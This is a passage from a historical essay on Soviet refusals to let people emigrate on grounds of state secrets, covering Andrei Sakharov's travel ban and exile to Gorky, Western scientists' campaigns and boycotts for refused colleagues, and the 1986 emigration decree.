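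The meeting's English-language papers are in a Moscow archive as Blishchenko, Arzt and colleagues' *Materials for the symposium “Refusal to leave the country for security reasons”* (1987). They include summaries of the talks, a copy of the Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, and a memorandum on how the United States restricted travel by its citizens who had seen secrets. The archive's catalogue dates the symposium to 23–25 October, but the Jewish Telegraphic Agency reported it at the time as a November event, so the catalogue probably has the wrong month.

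The choice of papers shows that the refuseniks had moved beyond denying that they knew secrets to asking what a government could reasonably demand of people who did. That question did not depend on anyone's word about his own past. The denials still mattered, but the participants had an obvious interest in making them, and nobody outside the KGB could check more than a few.

### The cases that remain open

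For most refused engineers, the record gives only their employer and how many years they waited. Evgeny Yakir waited thirteen years because his work had been secret, and Roald Zelichonok waited ten. No published source shows whether their work was harmless.

In cases like theirs, the first refusal could have come from caution as easily as from deceit. OVIR knew what clearance a man had held but could not easily find out whether he had used it. The KGB's own review of clearances in 1988 suggests that many of these people knew no secrets, but an official with a signed form in front of him could sincerely believe that they did.

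Caution explains an eighth or twelfth refusal much less well than an early one. The timing of the exits in the long cases also followed politics more closely than the number of years that had passed. Levich left after Senator Kennedy had spoken to Brezhnev, Meiman left after the senators' letter, and Lerner got his visa about ten months after the newspaper had ruled it out. This shows that secrets did not decide when these men could leave, though they may still have been why OVIR first refused them. Lerner's field, control theory, has obvious uses in guiding missiles, and nobody has published what his department did for the military before 1971.

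## Andrei Sakharov's travel ban and exile to Gorky

Unlike Lerner and most of the others the state refused to let out, Andrei Sakharov indisputably knew weapons secrets. In 1948 he joined Igor Tamm's group of theorists working on a hydrogen bomb, and in 1950 he moved to Arzamas-16, the closed weapons centre at Sarov. He was the main designer of the bomb tested in August 1953, in which a thermonuclear component boosted a fission explosion. He was also mainly responsible for the idea behind the "superbomb" of November 1955, which used the radiation from a fission bomb to set off fusion. The United States had tested a deliverable superbomb in March 1954.

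Sakharov spent eighteen years at Arzamas-16. In 1967 he wrote to Brezhnev in defence of imprisoned dissidents and lost his post as a department head, but he remained deputy scientific director. In May 1968 the KGB obtained a copy of his essay "Progress, Coexistence, and Intellectual Freedom", and the authorities then withdrew his clearance because of his politics. He had no access to secrets after 1968. In 1969 he returned to the Lebedev Physics Institute in Moscow, where he had been a graduate student.

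### The pledge and the warning of 1973

While doing secret work, Sakharov promised not to disclose what he learned or have contact with foreigners. The KGB thought both promises still bound him after he left that work. In March 1973 he offered to act as guarantor for Yuri Shikhanovich, an arrested mathematician. KGB officers refused, partly because he was regularly meeting foreigners while "privy to important government secrets", according to a report in the Stalin Digital Archive.

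That summer he gave a critical interview to a Swedish correspondent, Olle Stenholm. On 15 August Mikhail Malyarov, the deputy procurator-general (the second-ranking state prosecutor), telephoned and asked him to come in. Sakharov recalls in *Sakharov*, an extract from his memoirs, that Malyarov told him meeting the foreign press could count as a breach of his pledge not to disclose secrets. The KGB dated the conversation to 16 August and recorded Sakharov's answer that the pledge covered only his past work.

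Malyarov treated Sakharov's promises to keep secrets and to avoid foreigners as the same obligation. A duty to keep quiet about bomb designs can reasonably last a lifetime, since the designs may stay dangerous. A ban on meeting foreigners makes sense for someone who is still learning secrets every week, but five years after Sakharov had left secret work, it mainly prevented him from talking about politics.

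Sakharov responded by inviting some 30 Western correspondents to his flat on 21 August. A week later the newspapers printed a letter from forty academicians denouncing him, and in September he wrote to the US Congress in support of the Jackson amendment. On 17 September Andropov proposed that a Soviet leader should meet him and threaten to take away his titles and the 800 roubles a month that came with them. As an alternative, Andropov suggested offering him a job in Novosibirsk, Obninsk or another restricted city, to get him away from "his hostile surroundings and, above all, the Western press". He did not mention secrets. Andropov thus had the main idea of the Gorky exile more than six years before it took place.

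### The Nobel Prize

Sakharov married Elena Bonner, a doctor and disabled war veteran, in 1972. She had glaucoma and wanted an operation in Italy. The KGB opposed the trip, partly because it expected a campaign to let Sakharov travel too. He threatened to renounce all his state awards on the day heads of government met in Helsinki to sign the 1975 agreement. In July Andropov recommended letting Bonner go. OVIR was to warn her that her husband, "the bearer of important state and military secrets", would not be allowed to join her.

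Sakharov's wife, Yelena Bonner, was still in Italy on 9 October 1975, when the Nobel committee announced that he had won the Peace Prize. The next day Andropov sent the Central Committee a list of measures to discredit the award. They included an open letter from scientists, a satirical article in the newspaper *Trud*, and articles planted in the West on the absurdity of giving a peace prize to the inventor of a weapon of mass destruction. The last measure was to refuse Sakharov permission to collect the prize because he held state and military secrets. Andropov added that if "other options" arose, the matter should be settled according to the situation, which suggests that the refusal may not have depended on what Sakharov knew.

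The Politburo forbade the trip on 15 October, five days before Sakharov applied for an exit visa. In November OVIR told him he could not go because he knew "especially important state secrets". He said that the government evidently thought him politically suspect and that he found this insulting.

Bonner called the explanation a pretext. NZPA-Reuter's *Russia refuses Sakharov exit* reported that she told journalists in Florence that Sakharov had had no contact with state secrets since 1968, while several scientists still doing secret work often travelled abroad because they were "politically inoffensive". She named none of them, but the cases of Kurchatov and of the Ukrainian travellers "informed of secrets" in 1986 show that the practice existed. Tamm's case is even closer to Sakharov's, since the government let Tamm collect his Nobel Prize five years after he left the bomb project, and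 Sakharov had been away from it for seven.

The comparison with Tamm is imperfect because he left weapons work before the 1955 design existed, whereas Sakharov was deputy scientific director of a weapons centre until 1968 and probably knew about warheads still in service in 1975. A security officer could honestly have objected to Sakharov's trip and not to Tamm's. But security officers seem to have had little time to consider the question, since Andropov recommended the refusal one day after the announcement.

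Seventy-two members of the Academy signed the letter against Sakharov's Nobel Peace Prize. Five others declined, among them Kapitsa, whom Stalin had kept in the country in 1934. Kapitsa suggested that the Academy's leaders first invite Sakharov to discuss the matter.

The Nobel papers on the award, which became available in 2025, show how Sakharov's acceptance speech and Nobel lecture reached Oslo. Fouche and Adomaitis report in *Sakharov smuggled Nobel Prize speech to Oslo via embassy ploy, papers reveal* that Sakharov telephoned the Norwegian embassy in Moscow in early December and asked for Viggo Lange, a diplomat. He wanted to come before one o'clock and asked for someone to meet him in the street in case the police stopped him. Lange waited on the pavement until Sakharov arrived across the road in a chauffeured car, carrying the typescripts. A policeman watched with interest but did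 nothing. The ambassador, Petter Graver, promised to send the papers on to Bonner, and she read the speech in Oslo on 10 December. Sakharov spent that day outside a courtroom in Vilnius, where his friend Sergei Kovalev was on trial.

The travel ban had done little to protect secrets. If Sakharov could carry a bundle of typescript past a policeman into a Western embassy, he could have carried in a weapons design the same way.

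### What he was accused of giving away

On 16 November 1975 Andropov, the procurator-general Roman Rudenko, and Dmitri Ustinov, who oversaw defence matters, accused Sakharov of disclosing state secrets. They cited three conversations in late 1974 and early 1975 in which he had talked to foreign journalists about the size and number of Soviet missiles, the ministries that built missiles and warheads, and missiles with several warheads that could each hit a separate target. On a tape that customs officers took from a Canadian journalist, he put the number of such missiles at about 1,200.

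Specialists at the ministry that made nuclear weapons called all this a state secret, but their opinion remains classified. Rubenstein and Gribanov, who edited the KGB reports, think Andropov was exaggerating, because American and Soviet negotiators had been discussing the same matters since 1969. The dates also weaken the charge, because Sakharov said on the same tape that the multiple warheads were first tested in the autumn of 1973, five years after he lost his clearance. He may have heard this from former colleagues, which would have been a leak, but he had not learned it at Arzamas-16, and a travel ban could not have stopped him from repeating it to reporters in Moscow.

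The three men proposed sending Sakharov and Bonner to Sverdlovsk-44, a closed town built for making nuclear weapons, and giving him work there. The Politburo discussed the idea in November 1975 and January 1976 and put it off both times.

His memoirs gave the KGB better grounds for concern about weapons secrets. In October 1978 Andropov reported that Sakharov was writing about three key problems in creating thermonuclear weapons. The manuscript described the test of August 1953, gave the location of secret installations, and named the leading scientists, many of whom still worked there. Specialists judged the information secret "taken as a whole"; prosecutors had made a similar argument against Shcharansky in July. The Politburo approved a search of the flat, followed by an official warning. Instead, on 29 November, KGB agents stole the first pages while the family was out.

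Agents stole the manuscript again in March 1981 and October 1982. By then the KGB had changed its reasons. In an August 1982 memo, its new chairman, Vitaly Fedorchuk, explained that Sakharov was exaggerating his human rights work and judging Soviet policy from a hostile point of view. The published text does not mention weapons.

### The decision of January 1980

On 26 December 1979 Andropov and Rudenko asked the leadership to remove Sakharov from Moscow. They repeated the accusation about missiles and wrote that his conduct amounted to treason, which carried the death penalty. They advised against a trial because it would take at least two or three months, including the investigation, during which the West would campaign for him, and they could not legally use the evidence as propaganda until the court proceedings ended. They proposed sending him by administrative order to a part of the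 country closed to foreigners.

On 3 January 1980 the Politburo agreed to exile Sakharov. The minutes are short, and nobody in them mentions secrets. Gromyko complained about the response Sakharov got abroad. Ustinov, by now defence minister, was worried about his bad influence on other scientists. Mikhail Suslov, a senior ideologist, suggested acting in stages, starting by taking away his medals. Andropov replied that they had to settle the expulsion from Moscow at once, and named Gorky as the destination.

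Sakharov thought he was exiled mainly for condemning the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, but Andropov and Rudenko signed their proposal before he first called for a withdrawal on 1 January. They signed it the day after Soviet troops went in, around 25 December. His statements probably strengthened the resolve of the Politburo, which met two days after his call. The invasion itself must have made the decision easier, because détente was collapsing and the leaders had less American goodwill to lose.

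### Gorky

Police stopped Sakharov's car at 2 p.m. on 22 January and directed it to the procurator-general's office. There the first deputy, Alexander Rekunkov, read him a decree stripping him of his state awards, then told him he was being sent to Gorky, now Nizhny Novgorod, 250 miles east of Moscow. Sakharov refused to hand over the medals because he felt he had earned them. A special plane, with a doctor and luxury food on board, flew him and Bonner to Gorky the same day.

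The Chronicle of Current Events' *Sakharov in exile, January-April 1980* (1980) describes the conditions a local prosecutor then announced. Sakharov was to live under open surveillance and report to the police every ten days. He could not leave the city, meet foreigners or "criminal elements", or write to or telephone anyone abroad, including the children and grandchildren in America. The ban on writing abroad also covered scientific letters, according to AIP's *Exile in Gorky 1980-1986*. A policeman sat outside the flat day and night. At first the police let visitors in but detained and questioned them when they left. Within weeks they were turning away almost everyone.

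Although the Soviet authorities accused Sakharov of giving away defence secrets, they exiled him to Gorky, a city closed to foreigners because of its large arms industry. Western reporters could not follow him there. Dobrynin, the ambassador in Washington, attended a Politburo meeting where Andropov argued for a place of exile that foreign reporters could not reach.

Sakharov never saw a signed order for his exile. The KGB's file contains a draft decree expelling him from Moscow, but the government published only the decree about his awards. *Izvestia* attributed the expulsion to "competent organs", a common term for the KGB. According to the New York Times' *Moscow Complains Sakharov 'Blabbed' About Vital Secrets* (1980), *Izvestia* avoided the two legal terms for banishment, which only a court could impose after a trial. *Izvestia* claimed that Sakharov had "repeatedly blabbed" to foreigners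 about important state secrets. The magazine *New Times* added that he had sent, or tried to send, such information abroad.

Sakharov kept asking for an open trial. When a KGB major suggested that he register as a resident of Gorky to get a telephone, Sakharov refused because he had been sent there illegally. The police registered him anyway, and in February he mailed his identity papers to Rekunkov in protest. He was still a member of the Academy of Sciences, so he asked to attend its general assembly. Its governing body replied by telegram that his presence in Moscow was "not envisaged". The head of the American academy doubted that exchanges with Soviet scientists could continue.

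The authorities never charged Sakharov with anything. If they had believed their own accusation, the obvious step would have been to try him for treason. They could have closed the courtroom for the secret evidence, as they had for Shcharansky.

### Hunger strikes for other people's exit visas

None of Sakharov's hunger strikes in Gorky was for his own right to travel. The first was for Liza Alexeyeva, who was engaged to Bonner's son Alexei Semyonov. He had emigrated to the United States in 1978. The KGB's reasons for refusing her did not involve secrets. Her parents objected, although she was in her twenties, and Andropov claimed that the aunt in Israel who had invited her did not exist. The aunt did exist and was the mother of Bonner's son-in-law. In June 1981 Alexei married Liza by proxy in Butte, Montana, with a family friend standing in for her. Her parents then withdrew their objection,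 but OVIR still did not let her go.

On 22 November 1981, the day before Brezhnev was due to begin a state visit to West Germany, Sakharov and Bonner began a hunger strike. On 4 December the KGB put them in separate hospitals. They ended the strike after seventeen days, when officials promised to let Liza leave, and she flew out on 19 December. Sakharov had a heart attack a week later. Some fellow dissidents thought a young woman's marriage was too trivial a cause to justify the risk. He answered in his memoirs that he and Bonner felt directly responsible for her because the authorities had made her a hostage to his public activities.

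Sakharov's next hunger strikes were for Bonner, who needed heart treatment and wanted to have it abroad. In May 1984 the police detained her at Gorky airport. Sakharov fasted for 26 days that spring, according to sakharov.space's *Gorky Exile*. In August a court convicted Bonner of anti-Soviet slander and sentenced her to five years' exile in Gorky. Sakharov fasted again in 1985, for 178 days, while hospital staff force-fed him. That July he wrote to Gorbachev, offering to stop making public statements except in "exceptional situations" if she were allowed to go abroad.

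In September he signed a second declaration, addressed to Gorbachev and Viktor Chebrikov, now head of the KGB. He accepted that the refusal to let him travel was "well founded", because he had once had access to important military secrets, "some of which may still preserve its significance". Bonner promised not to speak to the press abroad. In October she received permission to travel. She left in December, had bypass surgery in Boston, and later returned.

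Sakharov wrote this declaration in a hospital, during a hunger strike, to get his wife an operation, so it is poor evidence that he thought the ban was fair. He worded it carefully, though, claiming only that some of what he knew might still matter. This was probably true of a thermonuclear designer even after seventeen years, at least for a country trying to build its first such weapon. Chebrikov's note to Gorbachev shows that the KGB wanted the declaration so that, if Bonner stayed abroad and asked for her husband to join her, the request could be refused with his written agreement.

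### Why the government did not deport him

In the September 1973 proposal, Andropov dealt with Sakharov alongside the novelist Alexander Solzhenitsyn, whom he considered at least as hostile. He suggested putting Solzhenitsyn on trial or finding a Western country to take him, and five months later the government sent him to West Germany. It never seems to have considered expelling Sakharov, although that would also have rid it of a critic. The most likely reason is Sakharov's years at Arzamas-16. Because he had built the bomb, he would also have been a very authoritative witness against Soviet arms policy in the West, which was another reason to keep him in the country.

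Other KGB documents support the view that Soviet leaders worried about the secrets Sakharov knew. In December 1979 Andropov claimed that foreign spies working as diplomats were using Sakharov to learn about his former work at a secret installation. Andropov gave no example of anything they had learned.

Yet the KGB tolerated contacts that would have been dangerous if Sakharov had been likely to pass on weapons data. By its own count, he visited foreign diplomatic missions eighty times between 1972 and 1979 and had more than 600 other meetings with foreigners. Bonner could have carried anything he remembered abroad, but the authorities let her go to Italy in 1975, 1977 and 1979. They later held back Meiman's wife as a security risk. The KGB approved Bonner's 1979 trip partly because it expected other dissidents to envy her. After the move to Gorky, she travelled to Moscow more than a hundred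 times before her arrest, and in one two-year period she went to the American embassy 35 times.

In June 1981 Andropov told the Central Committee that the exile was working as intended, because Western newspapers were printing fewer articles about Sakharov, radio stations were broadcasting less of his material, and the human rights movement had lost its leader. He did not claim that the exile had stopped any leak of military information.

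Both explanations are therefore partly right, but they apply to different decisions. Sakharov's knowledge of secrets probably explains why the government neither let him emigrate nor deported him. It also gave the government a defensible reason to refuse the Oslo trip, though the Politburo seems to have been more concerned about the prize. Officials exiled him to Gorky to stop him talking to reporters, not to protect secrets, but the charge of giving away secrets made the exile sound like a matter of defence.

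Sakharov last had access to secrets in 1968. He would have been free to leave in 1971 under Jackson's three-year limit, or in 1973 under the five-year limit that Moscow refuseniks later proposed. To hold him longer, the Soviet government would have had to argue that a bomb designer should be an exception.

### Return and the first trip abroad

In February 1986 Sakharov asked Gorbachev to release the dissident writer Anatoly Marchenko, who died in prison that December after a long hunger strike. On 15 December workmen unexpectedly installed a telephone in Sakharov's flat in Gorky. Gorbachev rang the next day to tell him he could return to Moscow, and on 23 December Sakharov and Bonner arrived there by train in front of nearly all the city's foreign correspondents.

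Sakharov first visited the United States in 1988, when he met President Reagan, President-elect George H. W. Bush and Edward Teller, a leading designer of the American hydrogen bomb. None of the KGB reports printed in his file covers the decision to let him travel. His knowledge of weapons was twenty years old by then, but only three years earlier the KGB had obtained a statement from him that some of it might still matter. The change in Soviet politics therefore explains the trip better than the age of his secrets does.

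## Campaigns by Western scientists for refused colleagues

Western scientists had campaigned for refused and imprisoned colleagues since the early 1970s, but they never agreed on whether to do it by talking to Soviet scientists or by refusing to. After returning to Moscow, Sakharov told interviewers that Western academies had helped to end his exile. Frank Press, then president of the US National Academy of Sciences, passed this on with satisfaction. But by then the Academy had cut back its ties with Soviet science and then restored them, so it is unclear which policy deserved the credit.

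### The organisations

The Committee of Concerned Scientists began work in 1972 and by 1980 had about 4,000 American members, whose contributions funded it. In a fund-raising letter, the Committee of Concerned Scientists (1979) asked for dues of $15 and said rising costs had forced it to suspend its newsletter.

A group at the Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory in California founded SOS (Scientists for Orlov and Shcharansky) in 1977. Yuri Orlov, an accelerator physicist, led the Moscow Helsinki Group, and in 1978 a court sentenced him to twelve years, the first seven in a strict-regime camp. Andrew Sessler, one of the SOS founders, writes in *Physicists and the Eternal Struggle for Human Rights* (1995) that they paid for their first big event with their own credit cards. They brought Shcharansky's wife Avital to the United States during his trial, and more than 5,000 people came to a rally in Berkeley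 to hear her and the singer Joan Baez.

Professional societies had their own committees. On 31 January 1980, nine days after Sakharov's exile, Herman Feshbach of the American Physical Society told a congressional hearing that the society had about 60 Soviet cases on file, including those of Irina Brailovsky, Lerner and Meiman (U.S. Congress, *The Helsinki Forum and East-West Scientific Exchange*, 1980). Sessler dates the society's committee on the freedom of scientists to 1980, but Feshbach described several years of its work at the hearing. The American Association for the Advancement of Science had a similar committee.

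Two mathematicians, Henri Cartan in France and Israel Halperin in Canada, ran the International Campaign–Orlov and Shcharansky, which wrote to Gorbachev in September 1985. At its Brussels meeting in November 1987, the International Federation of Scientists for Soviet Refuseniks proposed a one-year limit on refusals on secrecy grounds.

### Letters, visits and journals

The easiest thing a scientist could do was sign an appeal. The Jewish Telegraphic Agency (JTA) reported that 28 American computer scientists cabled Brezhnev to ask for Shcharansky's release because he was ill and not getting proper treatment. The Harvard Crimson's *Scientific Dissent* reported that after Sakharov's exile, 29 physicists at Harvard and 56 at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology warned the Soviet Academy that exchanges would suffer. In November 1987, JTA reported, 175 specialists in fluid dynamics petitioned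 for Benjamin Charny and Leonid Dikii, whom the authorities had refused permission to emigrate since 1979.

Most letters got no answer. In the winter of 1976–77 the American Physical Society complained that Mark Azbel was not receiving the journals it sent for the Moscow seminar. Anatoly Alexandrov, the president of the Soviet Academy, replied in March that he knew nothing of the "so-called seminar" and that Azbel did not work for the Academy. Despite this dismissive reply, the authorities let Azbel emigrate three months later.

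In December 1978, eight Americans planned to attend a refusenik conference in Moscow, but five did not get visas. Two of these, the physicists Bernard Cooper and John Parmentola, applied again and entered the Soviet Union two months later. They counted about 200 refusenik families in Moscow, including 25 families of scientists. They advised future visitors to lecture at official institutes as well as at refusenik seminars, and to raise individual cases with the institute directors.

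Their report, printed with the hearing, lists fifteen refuseniks and the officials responsible for each. Naming these officials was a good tactic because employers decided whether a former employee still knew secrets, and a visiting mathematician was much more likely to meet a rector than a KGB officer. The report lists Anatoly Logunov, the rector of Moscow State University, as responsible in Irina Brailovsky's case. He had admitted not signing a letter stating that her work there involved no secrets.

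David Apirion, a microbiologist from St Louis, went to the Soviet Union on an exchange in 1980. The police jailed him for a night because he had openly visited refuseniks and mentioned them at the start of a lecture in Kyiv (Doel 2025, *The successes and challenges of US–Soviet scientific communication*).

Sending journals to refused scientists worked badly. In 1979 the American Physical Society sent the physicist Yuri Golfand fifty issues of *Physical Review Letters*. He received seven, and wrote that the list of arrivals looked like "a record of any random process". Refused scientists also had trouble publishing. Kapitsa, who edited the main Soviet physics journal, told Azbel that he could not print Azbel's work without an "expert's" certificate, and the post made it hard to submit papers to Western journals instead. Some documents were carried out by hand, including a letter from Sakharov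 and Meiman that was smuggled to SOS.

Honours from abroad showed officials that foreigners had not forgotten a scientist. These included the Israeli professorships and the American Physical Society's 1978 nuclear physics prize, which Sergei Polikanov shared. The Soviet authorities did not let him attend the ceremony that April, but he collected the prize at the society's 1979 meeting, after he had emigrated.

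After Victor Brailovsky's arrest in 1980, the Committee of Concerned Scientists held weekly "Seminars in Exile" around the United States. In 1984, when the authorities would not let Elena Bonner go abroad for treatment, SOS recruited 55 Western scientists who offered to stay in the Soviet Union as a guarantee that she was travelling only for medical reasons. She did not leave until the end of 1985.

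### Refusing to take part

Western conference organisers had some power because Soviet institutes wanted to send people. But often about half the Soviet scientists who had announced papers did not arrive, and officials sometimes sent a replacement nobody had invited. John Edsall, a Harvard biochemist, thought organisers should let replacements attend but not speak. Two Nobel laureates, Alfred Hershey and Howard Temin, joined the leaders of the Committee of Concerned Scientists in urging geneticists to boycott their 1978 world congress in Moscow (Jewish Telegraphic Agency, *Urge Boycott of Moscow Congress*). SOS tried to move other meetings out of the Soviet Union.

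The Association for Computing Machinery, with over 40,000 members, went further in October 1977, when it resolved not to cooperate with any meeting in the Soviet Union. Sakharov said it had "hit exactly the right nail". Other protests did not last. A group of American theoretical physicists cancelled a joint symposium after Orlov's trial in 1978. Physics Today (1979) reported that a year later they were planning to attend a workshop in Soviet Armenia. One of them, Elihu Abrahams, said they had been responding to "a very dramatic moment" and never meant to break off relations indefinitely.

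Three later refusals were larger. The table gives their terms.

| Protest | Who took part | What they refused | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| First SOS pledge, 1979 | More than 2,400 American scientists | For most signers, all personal cooperation with the Soviet Union | Until Orlov and Shcharansky were free |
| National Academy of Sciences, February 1980 | The Academy, after its council voted 10 to 3 | Joint symposia, seminars, workshops and new projects | Six months, later extended to 1985 |
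| Second SOS pledge, from 12 May 1980 | 7,900 scientists in 44 countries | Visiting the Soviet Union or receiving Soviet scientists | Until the end of the Madrid conference on the Helsinki agreement, due to open that November |

The signers of the first pledge included 13 Nobel laureates and 113 members of the National Academy, according to the Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *2400 U.S. Scientists Warn USSR*. Some signers promised less than the majority did. They might still take part in existing exchanges, but they would oppose expanding them and would not attend international conferences in the Soviet Union. The second pledge, printed in full in PS's *Letters to the Editor*, allowed personal communication with Soviet scientists "in the interests of promoting human rights and world peace". The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) circulated a separate pledge on behalf of Sakharov.

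The Academy's suspension affected a small number of meetings. The first was a conference on lasers at the University of Arizona, which was expecting 20 Americans and 15 Soviet scientists. Some of the three council members who voted against the suspension reportedly wanted a longer one, according to Nature's *Hamburg forum a success* (1980). Individual scientists continued their visits, which the council left to each person's conscience. A party file in the Bukovsky Archive's *US and Soviet Academies of Science* (2016) shows that the Academy was also proposing arms control talks to its Soviet counterpart that June and August.

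### Boycott or contact

Valentin Turchin, a computer scientist who had chaired the Amnesty International group in Moscow before he emigrated, argued that Soviet leaders ignored all appeals and would respond only to measures that hurt them. He proposed that Western scientists suspend all contact for a fixed term, perhaps a year, and then decide from Soviet behaviour whether to continue. He thought some meetings did harm because eminent visitors lent their reputations to the government that had jailed Orlov. He was sure that scientists' refusals of contact had already saved an unknown number of people from arrest, but there is no way to check this.

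Anthony Ralston, who spoke for the computing society at the congressional hearing, said he had never seen even anecdotal evidence that quiet diplomacy helped anyone. Soviet officials chose their travellers on political grounds, so in his view Americans were giving up little real science. He also thought the American lead in computing gave the society's members unusual leverage.

Opponents of a boycott mostly agreed that Moscow wanted scientific contact. Philip Handler, president of the National Academy, told Congress that Soviet science craved "the stimulation and creativity of free minds" more than anything else. They disagreed about whether withdrawing contact would change anything. Feshbach thought a boycott would add little to the American grain embargo and the Olympic boycott. The Soviet science minister, Vladimir Kirillin, had resigned on the day Sakharov's exile was announced, and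 Feshbach saw both events as signs that hardliners were winning and cared less about scientific cooperation.

Opponents of a boycott also objected that it would isolate people in the Soviet Union. Victor Weisskopf, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, said that many of the Soviet scientists who worked with Americans sympathised with Sakharov, often secretly, and might one day influence their government. Max Gottesman of the Committee of Concerned Scientists pointed out that refuseniks relied on American visitors to help them remain scientists and, in some cases, stay out of prison.

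The committee wanted a "calibrated" response. It proposed that if Moscow denied visas to some members of a delegation, the rest should stay home and Americans should bar Soviet officials and "interpreters" who did no science. This approach seems the most sensible of the proposals, because it tied each penalty to an action that a Soviet official had taken and could reverse.

Many of the refused scientists supported strong measures. Sakharov and Meiman praised the first SOS pledge in their smuggled letter, and Polikanov called for large-scale restrictions after he left the Soviet Union. Refuseniks in both cities told Cooper and Parmentola how upset they were that American officials had signed new exchange agreements in February 1979, days after the Soviet authorities cancelled a visit to Shcharansky by his mother. But those in Leningrad also wanted visitors to press their institute directors,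 and they asked for subscriptions to *Science*. Little-known engineers had more to lose from a boycott than Sakharov, who would probably have kept his foreign contacts.

Individual scientists decided for themselves whether to keep working with Soviet colleagues. Kip Thorne, a theorist at the California Institute of Technology, continued his joint research on gravitational waves with Vladimir Braginsky in Moscow, according to Physics Today's *Sakharov exile triggers reaction in US physics community*. He thought contact between individual scientists mattered most when other channels were failing. A group of American climate researchers asked one another whether to attend a symposium in Siberia in July 1980, and four went.

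In February 1980, scientists from the 35 countries that had signed the Helsinki agreement met in Hamburg to discuss cooperation. Turchin had urged Americans to boycott the meeting while Orlov was in prison, predicting that it would at best produce a very mild resolution. Handler led the American delegation anyway, saying, "If we stop talking, we will have given up." The final statement was mild, as Turchin had predicted, and did not mention Sakharov. But it called respect for human rights one of the foundations of better cooperation, and the Soviets agreed to it. Handler had gone to Hamburg to establish that link between exchanges and human rights.

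### Did the campaigns work?

In its 1979 letter, the Committee of Concerned Scientists claimed that Levich, Azbel and "countless other scientists" had been able to leave largely because of efforts it had started or coordinated. The committee was asking for money at the time, and Senator Kennedy's conversation with Brezhnev explains Levich's departure at least as well, though campaigners may have helped bring the case to Kennedy's attention.

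Orlov's release shows more clearly what a campaign could do. In 1986 the American and Soviet governments were negotiating an exchange of accused spies. An American official told the human rights group US Helsinki Watch that the deal could include one persecuted dissident, and asked it to choose. The group was particularly concerned about Orlov, according to Open Society Foundations' *Yuri Orlov and the Legacy of Helsinki Watch*, and he went free that autumn. It was uncomfortably aware of the people it had not chosen. The spy case, which had nothing to do with science, explains why a dissident was released that year, and years of publicity help explain why it was Orlov. The campaigns may therefore have influenced who got out more than how many did.

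There is also some evidence that pressure delayed Sakharov's punishment. Handler believed his 1973 cable to the Soviet Academy had given Sakharov some small protection. Andropov's plan to move Sakharov out of Moscow dates from September of that year, but the leadership did not carry it out until 1980. These dates fit Handler's claim, though other things may have caused the delay.

Pressure often brought no quick result. The police arrested Victor Brailovsky six months after the second SOS pledge began, and his family waited until 1987 for permission to emigrate, despite the seminars held for him across America. Charny and Dikii were still waiting after eight years.

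The yearly emigration totals can't show whether the pledges worked, just as they can't for the Jackson–Vanik amendment. Scientists protested most when the Soviet government had done something outrageous, which it did most freely when relations with the United States were already bad. In 1980 the US government was also postponing high-level exchanges because of Afghanistan, so Soviet officials could hardly have told which penalties were for Afghanistan and which were for the treatment of Sakharov.

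A fairer test would compare scientists whom Western colleagues campaigned for with others who had similar jobs and access to secrets. The results would still be hard to interpret, because campaigners often took up people such as Meiman and Shcharansky for their political activity, which also gave the KGB reasons to hold them or, in some cases, to get rid of them.

The scientists were also pressing an institution with limited power, the Soviet Academy. The National Research Council's *Scientists, Engineers, and Track-Two Diplomacy* (2004) reports that the Academy would intervene only for its own former employees, who made up less than 10 per cent of the scientists on American lists. It replied that many of the others had once had access to secrets and that it could not say how long they would have to wait. Its officials privately told visiting Americans that they would like all the refuseniks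 to leave, because the refuseniks contributed nothing to Soviet science.

In 1985, after much argument, the National Academy's council decided to restore a broad programme of exchanges, although Sakharov was still in Gorky. The Academy's links with its Soviet counterpart had weakened so much that it had no realistic hope of getting help with individual cases. The decision was an admission that the long suspension had used up the leverage it was meant to provide. Sakharov was freed the following year, but Gorbachev had also come to power in 1985, so neither the suspension nor the new policy deserves much of the credit.

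In *Sakharov Release May Bolster Ties with West, Say Activists*, Mervis found campaigners unsure how to use Sakharov's return while keeping up the pressure. The U.S. and Soviet academies signed a new five-year agreement, and The Scientist's *U.S. Academy Encouraged By New Pact With Soviets* reported that the Soviet side had promised to relax its position on refuseniks. At a press conference in 1988, the Soviet Academy's president, Guri Marchuk, became the first Soviet official to admit publicly that many scientists had been treated improperly. By then the authorities were letting thousands of refuseniks leave each year.

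## Written rules and the five-year limit, from 1986 to present-day Russia

In November 1986 the Soviet government published the grounds on which it could refuse to let someone leave. The cabinet added eleven points to the nineteen in the 1970 Statute, effective 1 January 1987. The new points did not limit how long the government could keep someone in the country for knowing secrets. Parliament set a limit in May 1991, seven months before the Soviet Union dissolved.

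### The decree of 1986

Under the decree, citizens could apply to leave in order to join their family, marry, visit a seriously ill relative or settle an inheritance, or for "other reasons". Family meant a spouse, parent, child, brother or sister. The Jewish Telegraphic Agency reported that officials had to decide within a month, or within six if they needed to investigate further, and had to explain a refusal. The decree did not provide for appeals, and refused applicants had to wait six months before applying again.

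Officials could refuse permission to leave to people who knew state secrets, faced criminal charges, were serving a sentence or had given false information. They could also refuse anyone with "unfulfilled obligations" to the state, anyone who had harmed its interests on an earlier trip, and anyone whose departure would affect other citizens' rights or public order, health or morals. They could even refuse an applicant because the relative who had invited him had broken Soviet rules when emigrating.

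Under the decree, secrecy refusals lasted "until the circumstances which prevent exit have become ineffective", in the translation quoted in Helsinki Watch's *Toward the Rule of Law* (1989). The decree did not define a secret, specify who decided that it no longer needed protecting, or set out when officials had to approve an application. Pamela Cohen, who led an American federation of groups campaigning for Soviet Jews, complained that people refused over "regime considerations" still had no clear answer.

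Refuseniks were also pessimistic because officials might now accept invitations only from close family and no longer let those from strangers pass. Most Jews would then be unable to apply, and nobody could emigrate first and then invite the others. A student campaign group in New York called the decree "the most cruel form of fraud".

Jerry Goodman, who had lobbied for the Jackson–Vanik amendment, viewed the rules more favorably. He thought the government had at last admitted that people wanted to leave and that wanting to leave was not treason. He was right, but this was little help to an engineer with a clearance. He could now read the rule that kept him in the country, but it did not specify for how long.

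### The releases

In 1987 the authorities let many people emigrate who did not meet the new decree's requirements. The U.S. State Department's *Country Report on Human Rights Practices for 1987* says that many long-refused applicants emigrated although they had no close family abroad. Jewish emigration rose from 914 in 1986 to 8,155 in 1987. More than 14,000 Germans left, up from 793 the year before. Vladimir Slepak, whose emigration a Moscow newspaper had ruled out in February, received his exit visa that year.

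Officials continued to refuse others on secrecy grounds, including people who had never seen a secret and people who had done no secret work for more than a decade. Refuseniks who asked Pyotr Demichev's review commission for its members' names or for an appointment got neither.

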